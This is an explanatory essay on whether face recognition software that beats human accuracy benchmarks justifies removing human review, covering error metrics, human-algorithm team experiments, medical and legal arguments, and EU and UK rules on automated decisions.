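# When does beating a human accuracy benchmark justify removing human review of AI decisions?

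## What accuracy scores measure and what human review does

Human review of an AI decision means that a person examines the decision, and can reject it, before it takes effect. AI systems now score higher than people on many accuracy tests. Whether this makes human review a waste of time, or even a source of mistakes, depends on what the test measured and what the reviewer was there to do. Face recognition is a useful example because researchers have spent years testing both the algorithms and the people who check them, sometimes on the same photographs.

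The phrase "more accurate than humans" doesn't specify the task, and face recognition software is used for very different ones. An automated passport gate photographs a traveller and compares the picture with the one in the passport. The traveller claims to be a particular person, stands still and faces the camera. In a police investigation, a detective may submit a frame from a shop's security camera, which the software compares with millions of stored photographs to find the most similar faces. Nobody has claimed an identity, the picture may be blurred, and the person in it may not be in the collection. The same algorithm can do both jobs, and a vendor could quote the same benchmark score for both.

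### From photographs to decisions

The US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes the three steps of a face recognition algorithm. First, a detector finds the face in the image, then crops and resizes it, often to as little as 112 by 112 pixels. Second, a neural network converts those pixels into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on photographs of many thousands of people, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. Third, a comparator calculates a similarity score, a single number that measures how close two templates are.

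Pores and other fine details vanish in images this small. Forensic examiners prefer larger images, in which a mole that appears in only one of the two photographs can rule out a match, so a human reviewer may have evidence that the machine never received.

Each developer picks its own scale for similarity scores, and the National Academies list some that run from 0 to 1, from 2 to 3 and from 0 to 19,000. The scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance that two pictures show the same person. Low scores are also ambiguous, because a badly focused photograph of the right person can score as low as a sharp photograph of a stranger.

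The system's owner sets a threshold, and the system reports a match whenever the score exceeds it. The same algorithm can produce different results at different thresholds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a dispute between the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Amazon, whose Rekognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots of other people. The ACLU had used the default threshold of 80 percent. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99 percent for police work.

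### Two tasks and four error rates

The passport gate performs verification, or one-to-one comparison. It compares one image with the image for one claimed identity and decides whether they show the same person. A comparison is mated if the two images show the same person and non-mated if they do not. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mated comparisons that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of mated comparisons that it rejects.

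Identification, or one-to-many search, is the detective's task. The system compares one image, the probe, with each of the N entries in a stored gallery. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery (non-mated searches) that return someone anyway. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery (mated searches) that fail to return the right person. Each extra gallery entry adds another chance of a false match, so a search needs a higher threshold than a verification to keep the same level of security.

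Some search tests are closed-set, meaning that the person is always in the gallery, and others are open-set, meaning that they may not be. Closed-set scores tend to be high. The National Academies report that the leading algorithms of 2023, searching mugshots of 12 million people, returned the correct entry 99.9 percent of the time. That figure counts only searches for people who are in the gallery, so it doesn't measure what happens when the police look for someone they have never photographed, which is when an innocent person is most likely to turn up as a match.

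The table below works through all four rates with invented counts.

| Test | Mated trials | Missed | Non-mated trials | Wrongly matched | Miss rate | False positive rate | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, lenient threshold | 1,000 | 10 | 9,000 | 90 | FNMR 1.0% | FMR 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Verification, strict threshold | 1,000 | 91 | 9,000 | 9 | FNMR 9.1% | FMR 0.1% | 99.0% |
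| Open-set search | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 30 | FNIR 5.0% | FPIR 3.0% | 96.0% |

With the lenient threshold, the verification system turns away 10 genuine people and lets in 90 impostors. With the strict one, it turns away 91 genuine people and lets in 9 impostors. Both settings make 100 mistakes in 10,000 comparisons, so both are 99 percent accurate, but the difference between them would matter to an airline worried about queues or a laboratory worried about theft. Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of comparisons. Nine in ten of these involve impostors, so a device that rejected everybody would be 90 percent accurate.

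### Curves, areas and sensitivity

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve gives a fuller description by covering every threshold. It plots the share of mated pairs accepted (the true positive rate, TPR) against the share of non-mated pairs accepted (the false positive rate, FPR) as the threshold is gradually relaxed from one so strict that no pair passes. Guessing produces a diagonal line. The better the judge, the closer the curve comes to the corner where every mated pair passes and no other pair does.

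The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes this in one number, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen mated pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-mated pair. Researchers can also calculate an AUC for people who answer on a scale from "certainly different" to "certainly the same", by treating their ratings as similarity scores. This lets them compare people and machines on the same measure.

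Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures the same kind of skill from a single threshold:

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A companion measure, the criterion c, is minus half the sum of the same two terms, and it shows which way a judge leans: above zero towards "different", below zero towards "same". In the invented verification test, d′ is about 4.7 at the lenient threshold and 4.4 at the strict one, while c moves from 0 to about 0.9. The skill hardly changes but the caution changes a lot.

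Human judges also tend to favour one answer. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed pairs of faces to 801 untrained volunteers. A commercial algorithm would wrongly accept all the non-mated pairs at some operational threshold. The volunteers said "same" for 8.5 percent of the non-mated pairs that only the more lenient thresholds would accept, against 67 percent of mated pairs. Their sensitivity (d′) was 1.81, and their response bias (c) was 0.46, clearly towards "different". The researchers acknowledge that showing nine non-mated pairs for every three mated may have encouraged this bias. O'Toole (2020), in *Design and Implementation of Forensic Facial Identification Experts Test*, concludes that a test of examiners has to include both kinds of pair to separate skill from bias. An examiner who called every pair a match would get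 full marks on mated pairs.

AUC averages performance over all thresholds, including many that no border agency would consider. A working system uses one threshold, often a very strict one, and two judges with equal AUCs can perform very differently at that threshold.

### How "better than human" became a claim

The modern claim goes back to a system that fell just short of human accuracy. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) described a neural network that Facebook had trained on four million photographs of more than 4,000 people. The network reached 97.35 percent accuracy on the standard verification test of the time, cutting the error of the best earlier system by more than 27 percent. The researchers wrote that it was "closely approaching human-level performance".

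The test was *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a University of Massachusetts collection of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people. About three quarters of the faces are male, and Taigman and colleagues noted that professional photographers took most of the pictures. The collection has no babies and very few people over 80. Its pairs of different people are mostly easy to tell apart, because its makers drew them at random and two random strangers seldom look alike. Other researchers later built a harder version by having people pick 3,000 pairs of lookalikes to replace the random ones.

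*Labeled Faces in the Wild* now warns on its home page that a verification score is a poor guide to how well an algorithm will search a gallery, and that the collection was never meant for vetting commercial products before deployment. If DeepFace's 2.65 percent error fell equally on matching and non-matching pairs, the network would wrongly match about one in 38 pairs of different people. That error rate would make it useless for searching a police gallery, although the result was remarkable for research in 2014.

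Four years later, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) compared algorithms directly with experts in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. They gave 184 people and four algorithms the same 20 pairs of photographs, chosen to be hard for both humans and machines. Twelve pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people. The participants rated each pair on a seven-point scale. Everyone except the students had three months to do it and could use their usual tools.

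| Group | Number tested | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners, who may testify in court | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, who make faster checks for police | 30 | 0.87 |
| Superrecognizers, untrained people with a talent for faces | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

The oldest algorithm, from 2015, scored 0.68, level with the students. A 2016 algorithm scored 0.76, and two from 2017 scored 0.85 and 0.96. The best algorithm beat the median examiner, but 35 percent of examiners scored higher than it did. People's scores varied widely. In each of the three groups of face specialists, at least one person did worse than the median student. Only 7 of the 57 examiners judged all 20 pairs correctly.

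When an algorithm first slightly outperformed the typical examiner, the most accurate arrangement in the experiment still included an examiner. Phillips and colleagues rescaled the algorithm's scores to match the human ratings and averaged the two. One examiner averaged with the best algorithm reached a median AUC of 1.0, higher than two examiners averaged together. Adding the 2015 algorithm did not improve on a single examiner's accuracy.

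Twenty pairs are too few to estimate an error rate for a border or a police force, though. Only eight of the pairs were non-mated, so a single mistake is a false match rate of 12.5 percent, and no test of that size can distinguish a judge who errs once in a hundred impostors from one who errs once in a million. An AUC of 0.96 means that the algorithm correctly ordered about 92 of the 96 possible combinations of one mated and one non-mated pair. The study was still good evidence about the relative skill of people and machines on hard comparisons in 2018.

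Both results are now out of date. The main public benchmark is a continuing evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* gives its current name as the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), though it was long known as the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). The Federation of American Scientists reports that on 30 March 2026 the best algorithm at comparing two mugshots missed about 1 true match in 500, with the threshold set for one false match in a million. That is far better than DeepFace's roughly 1 in 38, and the leading algorithms now almost certainly beat the typical person at comparing two good photographs. However, people can't practically be tested at that threshold, because measuring a false match rate of one in a million would take millions of judgments.

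Still, a claim that algorithms outperform people has to specify which algorithm and which photographs, because error rates vary with both. The same leading system missed about 1 match in 30 when given kiosk photographs instead of mugshots. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that one newcomer ranked 112th among more than 350 algorithms on border photographs in a March 2026 round of results. That newcomer rejected 1.08 percent of true matches at the one-in-a-million setting, or about 1 genuine traveller in 93.

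### Three jobs that go by the name of review

Human review covers at least three jobs, and a machine's accuracy score is relevant to each in a different way.

One function of human review is to confirm or overturn the machine's decision about a single person. Its value depends on which decisions reach the reviewer. At a passport gate, an officer sees the travellers whom the machine rejects and can correct a false non-match, but doesn't see an impostor whom the machine accepts. In a casino that checks its guests against a list of known cheats, the staff see only the alerts, so they can dismiss a false positive but never hear about a cheat whom the system missed. The reviewer's accuracy on faces in general is therefore a poor guide to the value of the check. The relevant figure is accuracy on the cases that the machine passes along, which often involve strangers who look very much alike or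 a bad photograph.

Choosing from a candidate list is a different task. In police investigations, operators usually switch the threshold off and have the system return a fixed number of the most similar faces. NIST (2019) calls a search with a threshold T above zero "identification" and one with T = 0 "investigation". With no threshold, every search returns somebody, so the software's own FPIR is 100 percent. The person reviewing the list makes the decision, since the software has not made one for them to approve.

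Investigators accept this because weak matches can still be valuable. The National Academies describe a search of 12 million mugshots with a heavily blurred photograph, in which one algorithm ranked the right person 16th and another ranked him 42nd. A threshold strict enough to exclude strangers would have excluded him too. But a reviewer then has to reject all the other faces. A reviewer who wrongly accepts 1 percent of non-matching faces and checks 50 of them has a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent, of accepting at least one, if the errors are independent. Even professionals perform modestly on such lists. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites an experiment by White and colleagues in which professional examiners compared a probe with the eight most similar passport photographs from a gallery of more than a million. Their correct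 detection rate was about 70 percent, with lists from an older algorithm.

If the person were removed from this process, somebody would have to set a threshold instead. The system would then have a new FPIR and FNIR, which no test of its candidate lists has measured.

The remaining job is to give an independent second opinion. A person and a machine each judge the same pair of images without access to the other's answer, and a fixed rule such as averaging combines the two answers. This arrangement produced the perfect median score in 2018. It is less common than the other two, and the result does not automatically carry over to them, because an officer who has already seen the machine's answer can no longer judge independently.

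A second opinion doesn't always help, either. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) averaged the ratings of 73 people, from students to forensic examiners, with an algorithm's scores on 84 pairs of faces. The algorithm's AUC was 0.947. The average tended to be more accurate than either the person or the algorithm alone when their AUCs were within 0.092 of each other, so a person with an AUC of 0.855 could still improve on the algorithm's result. For most people with lower AUCs than that, the average was less accurate than the algorithm alone.

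## The case for removing review once the machine is more accurate

When Phillips and colleagues averaged people's answers with an algorithm's scores, people who were much less accurate than the algorithm usually made the result worse. A reviewer who can reject a decision has more influence than someone whose answer is averaged in, because the reviewer's answer replaces the machine's entirely. Some doctors and technologists therefore argue that people should stop reviewing a machine's decisions once it is reliably better than its reviewers.

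The bluntest versions of this argument come from medicine. In the *New York Times* in February 2025, the medical AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol reported growing evidence that AI outperforms doctors "even when they use it as a tool" (reprinted in Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine*, 2025). One of their remedies was to change how doctors train. An August 2026 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, co-written by Vinod Khosla and hosted by his investment firm, Khosla Ventures, went further. It predicts that in cognitive work AI alone will probably give better care than physicians, whether or not they use AI. According to Physicians Practice (2026), its authors think that AI will probably perform worse when people are assigned to catch its mistakes. They limit this claim to tasks on which AI is consistently superior, and they expect such systems to be ready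 for some workflows, maybe many, by 2030.

Few practising doctors seem to agree. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* cites a survey in which 99 percent of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Khosla invests in AI companies and the physicians were asked about their own jobs. Outside medicine, Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon's top security engineer considers human approval of AI actions a broken model because "humans are not terribly consistent".

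### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the fact that many decisions allow only one answer. The psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl illustrated this in 1996 with an applicant to dental school. If a formula predicts that the applicant will do well and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school can't follow both, because it can't admit and reject the same person. Somebody has to decide in advance whether to follow the formula or the committee.

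The natural choice is the judge with the lower expected loss, which is the average cost of its mistakes. For a passport check:

expected loss = p × FNMR × (cost of rejecting a genuine traveller) + (1 − p) × FMR × (cost of admitting an impostor)

where p is the share of travellers who are genuine. Suppose that 10,000 people arrive and 100 of them are impostors. A machine rejects 1 percent of the genuine travellers and admits 2 percent of the impostors, so it makes 99 + 2 = 101 mistakes. An officer rejects 10 percent of the genuine travellers and admits 1 percent of the impostors, which makes 990 + 1 = 991 mistakes. The officer is better at stopping impostors, but would be the better choice only if admitting one impostor were worse than turning away 891 genuine travellers. Even then, the machine's owner could raise its threshold.

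The next step concerns what happens when the weaker judge can overrule the stronger one. If there are only two possible answers, overturning a wrong decision always fixes it and overturning a right one always spoils it. So:

change in accuracy = k(1 − a) − ra

where a is the machine's accuracy, k is the share of its wrong decisions that the reviewer overturns, and r is the share of its right decisions that the reviewer overturns. Review helps only if k/r is greater than a/(1 − a). For a machine that gets 82 of 84 cases right, the reviewer must be more than 41 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. At 99.9 percent accuracy the figure is 999 times. As the machine improves, it leaves the reviewer fewer mistakes to fix and more correct answers to spoil.

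Review also takes time, which makes people wait longer for a decision. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), volunteers took an average of 18 minutes to judge 170 pairs of faces, or about six seconds a pair. Even at that pace, a million checks would take nearly 1,700 hours. If the checks also lower accuracy, travellers wait longer for a decision that is more likely to be wrong.

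### When people overrule a face recognition system

Carragher and Hancock's five experiments tested whether people can improve on an accurate machine when they make the final decision. They recruited volunteers online in Britain. Each judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 with a line on the screen such as "Computer says: same". A control group saw only that the computer was offline, and the group's accuracy did not change. The instructions told volunteers to correct the computer whenever they thought it was wrong.

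The computer's answers came from a real algorithm that had classified all 168 pairs correctly. In most of the experiments, the researchers therefore added mistakes by reversing its answers on the pairs closest to its threshold, where it had come nearest to an error. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| What the volunteers saw | Machine alone | People alone | People shown the machine's answer |
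|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 97.6 | 75.5 | 83.5 |
| Answer and similarity score | 97.6 | 76.2 | 86.6 |
| Answer, with accuracy disclosed | 92.9 | 76.6 | 84.0 |
| Answer, with accuracy undisclosed | 92.9 | 74.3 | 81.2 |
| Answer, wrong only on pairs easy for people | 90.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Answer, wrong only on pairs hard for people | 90.5 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
| Answer from a poor machine, accuracy disclosed | 54.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 |
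| Answer from a poor machine, accuracy undisclosed | 54.8 | 76.0 | 75.0 |

Every accurate machine made people more accurate, but in every case they would have done better still by copying its answers. In the first row, the machine was right on 82 of 84 pairs, while the volunteers, who could see its answers, were right on about 70. They must have overturned between 12 and 14 of its correct answers on average, and it had made only two mistakes for them to correct. They did this even though the researchers had told them, truthfully, that the computer would be right 97.6 percent of the time. Showing the similarity score as well made no significant difference, and neither did hiding the machine's accuracy.

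The experiment with easy errors is the most troubling for supporters of review. A common reason for keeping a person involved is that machines sometimes make mistakes anyone could spot. Carragher and Hancock therefore built a machine that was wrong only on pairs that at least about nine in ten people had judged correctly without help. Volunteers averaged 82.9 percent, although fixing those mistakes and copying every other answer would have given them nearly 100 percent. They did worse on the easy pairs when the machine gave the wrong answer than when they saw no answer.

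Using the poor machine did people no measurable harm, even when they didn't know how inaccurate it was. They could apparently judge whether a machine was good overall, but they couldn't tell which of a good machine's answers to reject.

In a later experiment, people working with a machine came closer to its accuracy but still didn't match it. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested 160 Americans on a different set of faces. Each person judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with a machine that was right 95 percent of the time. With the machine's help, average accuracy rose from 82.2 percent to 91.3 percent. The 30 people who said they didn't trust the machine gained less than the rest, but even those who trusted it were less accurate than it was. Before the second half, volunteers knew the machine's accuracy but predicted they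 would score 81.5 percent with its help, and only 12 expected to beat it. People who rated themselves highly were not significantly more accurate.

A few volunteers reached 100 percent with the machine's help, which suggests that careful selection might produce useful reviewers. But choosing them would be difficult, because three people who scored 100 percent alone then made one, two and three mistakes on the new pairs when they had help.

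In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data from the five earlier experiments and compared the results with mathematical models of how two judges might share a decision, ranging from very efficient to very inefficient. The volunteers' performance with the machine came closest to the least efficient models. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes one explanation from earlier research. People move their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before answering "same", in the direction of the machine's advice, but not far enough. When a very reliable machine's answer is "same", a reviewer should need strong evidence to disagree, but people disagree on weaker evidence.

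The volunteers were all members of the public who earned a small fee and faced no consequences for mistakes. Professionals might take more care, though Carragher and Hancock cite a test in which passport officers were no better on average than untrained people at matching unfamiliar faces, with individual scores from 57 to 95 percent. The title of Marginal Revolution's blog post about the experiments, *Computers are Better at Recognizing Faces than Cyborgs* (2022), is still too broad. The experiments tested only one way of combining a person with a machine, in which the person sees the machine's answer and then makes the final decision, as in a lot of human review.

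### Evidence from other fields

Psychologists debated a version of this question long before modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions, such as which prisoners would reoffend, with those of simple statistical rules. The rules did as well as the experts or better in nearly all of them. In 2000, Grove and colleagues made the same comparison across 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that the rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies and the experts in 6 to 16 percent.

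This is strong evidence that even a crude mechanical rule can be more accurate than an expert. It is weaker evidence about review, because most comparisons were between an expert and a rule working separately. The studies don't show what happens when the expert sees the rule's answer first.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

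In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, people and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54), as supporters of removal would predict. One study in the analysis shows both effects. The AI was 73 percent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55 percent for people alone and 69 percent for people using the AI. The AI was also 73 percent accurate at classifying pictures of birds, but people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore advice about it.

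In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The average therefore describes review as organizations commonly practise it, and is much weaker evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and they showed a small gain over the better of the person or the AI alone (g = 0.22), which could easily have been due to chance.

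Later evidence mostly supports the finding. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023, so the problem might have been fading. But in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) looked at experiments with generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis, and found a slightly larger loss compared with the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out the outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

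For the newer analysis, AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average can predict what would happen at a particular border or hospital. Still, the two analyses together make it unreasonable to assume that adding a person improves the decisions of a more accurate machine.

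### What the argument needs in order to work

The first requirement is a way to compare the seriousness of different mistakes. Accuracy scores count all errors equally, as do most of the experiments. Defenders of removing review can often meet this requirement at a border. Noyes and Hill, in *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching*, report that European guidelines allow passport gates to accept at most 0.1 percent of impostors and reject at most 5 percent of genuine travellers. These limits can replace an explicit weighting of the two errors, since a system must meet both. Meeting both can be hard. In Noyes and Hill's illustration, a system that accepts 10 percent of impostors rejects 13 percent of genuine travellers, and tightening the first figure to 0.1 percent raises the second to 53 percent.

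It is much harder to say how many missed suspects would be as bad as one wrongful arrest. Without an answer, a police force can't calculate whether the software or a person has the lower expected loss, however accurate the software is.

The argument also assumes that the person and the machine do the same job on the same cases. This was true in the experiments, where volunteers reviewed every pair. At a passport gate, the officer sees mainly the travellers whom the machine has rejected. The machine in the invented example rejects 99 genuine travellers and 98 impostors, so although it is 99 percent accurate overall, only about half of its rejections are correct. For review to help, the officer therefore needs to be only slightly more likely to overturn a wrong decision than a right one, rather than dozens of times more likely.

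If the officer performs as well on these travellers as on everyone else, about 89 of the 99 genuine ones get through, along with one extra impostor. Total mistakes fall from 101 to about 13, even though the officer is 90 percent accurate and the machine 99 percent. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because people often struggle with the same faces as the machine. Still, a less accurate reviewer can improve a more accurate machine when the machine selects the cases for review. The 5 percent ceiling depends on having such a reviewer, since otherwise up to one genuine traveller in 20 would be stuck at the gate.

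When a police search returns only a candidate list, the person and the machine do different jobs, so neither can be chosen as the better judge.

Finally, the argument assumes that the reviewer knows nothing the machine doesn't. Meehl himself described an exception, in which a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Similarly, a border officer can learn more by asking questions and inspecting the passport by hand, and a doctor can learn more by examining the patient. The *JAMA* article partly answers this objection. According to Medical Economics, the research it relies on includes reports of language models outperforming physicians at gathering information as well as at diagnosis.

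Defenders could also reply that reviewers too often think they have found an exception the machine missed. Carragher and Hancock's volunteers overturned about one in six of the machine's correct answers, with no special knowledge to justify doing so. But those volunteers had only the two photographs the machine had already compared, so the experiments don't show how well people would use extra information. Defenders can meet this last condition for a remote check of two images, where the reviewer has no other information. For an officer standing in front of the traveller, they would need to test the officer with everything an officer can normally see and ask.

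## The case for keeping review whatever the score

The case for removing review compares the harm done by a machine's mistakes with the harm done by a reviewer's. Many lawyers, campaigners and legislators think this leaves out much of a reviewer's purpose. In their view, somebody has to be accountable for a decision, and the person it affects has to be able to challenge it. People can also use facts that the machine never received, and some mistakes are too serious to accept however rare they are. A better benchmark score wouldn't resolve any of these concerns, but they don't all support the same kind of check.

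### Looking again and looking elsewhere

Suppose face recognition software searches a police gallery for a shoplifter and returns a man from another town. A reviewer can re-examine the match by comparing the same two photographs, or an investigator can look for evidence beyond the photographs to corroborate it, such as where the man was that day or whether his fingerprints are on the shop counter.

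Having a person re-examine a match gives weak protection against lookalikes. If the software picked the wrong man because he resembles the thief, the reviewer sees the same resemblance. The Federation of American Scientists warns that having a person confirm the software's matches is not enough, because the software makes its errors in difficult cases, where people may be unable to correct them.

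Adding a second reviewer may not help much either. Suppose one reviewer approves 20 of every 100 false matches. If the second reviewer is equally accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve only 4, but if the same 20 faces fool them both, the second reviewer catches none of the first's mistakes. Checking a suspect's alibi avoids this problem, because where he was doesn't depend on what he looks like.

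A witness choosing from a photo lineup judges by appearance, as the software does, so the witness's choice is not fully independent evidence. In the experiment in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, people picked an innocent lookalike more often when the software had found him in the largest gallery. The paper also quotes American Psychological Association guidelines recommending that police have evidence-based grounds to suspect someone before putting that person in a lineup.

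### Somebody to answer for the decision

A court can ask an officer why she approved an arrest, and her superiors can discipline her if her reasons were bad, but nobody can question or discipline a similarity score. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who argued that having to give reasons disciplines officials and lets others review what they did.

This is a good argument for having an accountable person, but that person doesn't have to be the one who checks the photographs. A police chief who buys the software and writes the rules for its use may have more influence over its mistakes than the officer at the screen. The argument also supports checking other evidence rather than re-examining the photographs, because an officer who can say only that the two faces looked alike to her has added little to the software's answer. Checking the man's alibi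 would give her a separate reason for her decision.

### A decision that people can challenge

Explaining a decision to someone doesn't give them a way to challenge it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a woman denied a loan because of her short credit history and high debts. She knows the reason but has no way to show that the decision was wrong. The paper proposes a right to run the system again with altered inputs, so that she can collect evidence for an appeal. It bases this right on procedural fairness, meaning that people deserve a chance to present evidence, rather than on a prediction that appeals will improve outcomes. The argument would therefore hold even if human review were shown to lower average accuracy.

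*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes two grounds for challenging a decision. In an epistemic challenge, a person argues that the decision misjudged what the available data supported. In a normative challenge, they argue that it was wrong about the facts. In the paper's example, a student accused of cheating who did not cheat should be able to overturn the decision as a matter of moral principle.

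If a face recognition system matches a man to a thief who looks exactly like him, re-examining the photographs won't clear him, because they do support a match. He needs someone who will consider evidence that he was elsewhere.

That evidence can be useful without proving his innocence. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and requires only the first for a decision to count as contestable. A bus ticket from another town, with no name on it, might justify a review without clearing him.

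People usually challenge a decision after it has taken effect, so this argument supports a right of appeal more directly than it supports review beforehand. An appeal may be enough for a traveller rejected by a passport gate, who can walk over to a staffed desk, but it is not enough for someone in jail. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months behind bars after police arrested him following a face match, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The case for review before a decision takes effect is much stronger when an appeal can't give back what the person has lost.

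### Facts outside the photographs

Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg applies especially to police facial recognition searches. However well an algorithm compares faces, it can't take account of an alibi that nobody has given it. The Federation of American Scientists describes a Tennessee grandmother whom police jailed for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Neither photograph showed her travel history, so a benchmark of photographs could not have measured how well anyone would use that information.

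This is probably the best reason not to treat an accuracy score as permission to act. But it is an argument for gathering more information, and human review is only one way to do that. If software could reliably check travel records and phone locations, the argument would be no reason to prefer a human investigator. It also doesn't justify paying someone to look at the same two images, unless that person can see details the software discarded.

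### Errors that no rate can excuse

Some people who oppose removing human review object to weighing a wrongful imprisonment against time saved or thieves caught. In the expected-loss formula, this amounts to assigning wrongful imprisonment an infinite loss. Police who applied this literally could never arrest anybody, because every method of identifying people, including human judgment, sometimes fails.

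A more workable version sets a minimum procedure instead of a maximum error rate. It would forbid the police to arrest someone because of a resemblance alone. If an upgrade reduces the number of innocent people the software names from ten in 10,000 searches to one, that is real progress, but the police owe that one person the same check they owed the ten. This version again favours corroboration over a second look at the match, since a second person who sees the resemblance hasn't supplied any other ground for the arrest.

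### What the law requires

Legislators have adopted parts of this view, mostly without separating the two kinds of check. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorizes it. Under the first two, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A separate EU directive places similar restrictions on the police.

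Article 22 has no exception for systems that are more accurate than people. It also doesn't specify what evidence the reviewer has to consider, so a person who compares the same photographs again and has real power to change the result could probably satisfy it.

The EU's AI Act is more specific about face recognition. Under Article 14(5), on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, nobody using a remote biometric identification system may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Commission's *Recital 17* defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database.

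The Act's preamble, in a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says two people must check a match because an incorrect one has significant consequences. It allows one of them to be the system's operator. Neither that passage nor Article 14(5) requires them to look beyond the images.

The two-person rule, however, does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A country could therefore exempt its police, who have some of the strongest reasons to search for faces and can do some of the most harm if a match is false.

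The police would still face a weaker restriction. Article 26(10), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, bars them from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of a search of recorded images. The compliance company Prighter quotes a similar ban in the Act for live face recognition. The wording leaves unclear whether a decision is still based "solely" on the software's output if an officer looks at the same photographs and agrees with it.

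One-to-one verification falls outside the two-person rule. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the examples of unlocking a phone and of a police officer checking a driver's fingerprint against the one stored on an identity card. The exemption fits the lower risk of verification compared with search, but the legal boundary depends on whether the person actively takes part, not on how many comparisons the system makes. The Commission also exempts a camera at a stadium entrance that checks people against a list of banned fans, because they have to step in front of it. That one-to-many search can confuse an innocent fan with anyone on the list.

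The two-person rule is not yet in force. In July 2026, the EU postponed its start to 2 December 2027 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The restriction on police searches of recorded images follows the same timetable. The ban on acting solely on live face recognition has applied since February 2025.

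Britain has moved towards allowing more automation. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22, with the last of the changes taking effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organization may now automate many significant decisions if it tells people about each decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

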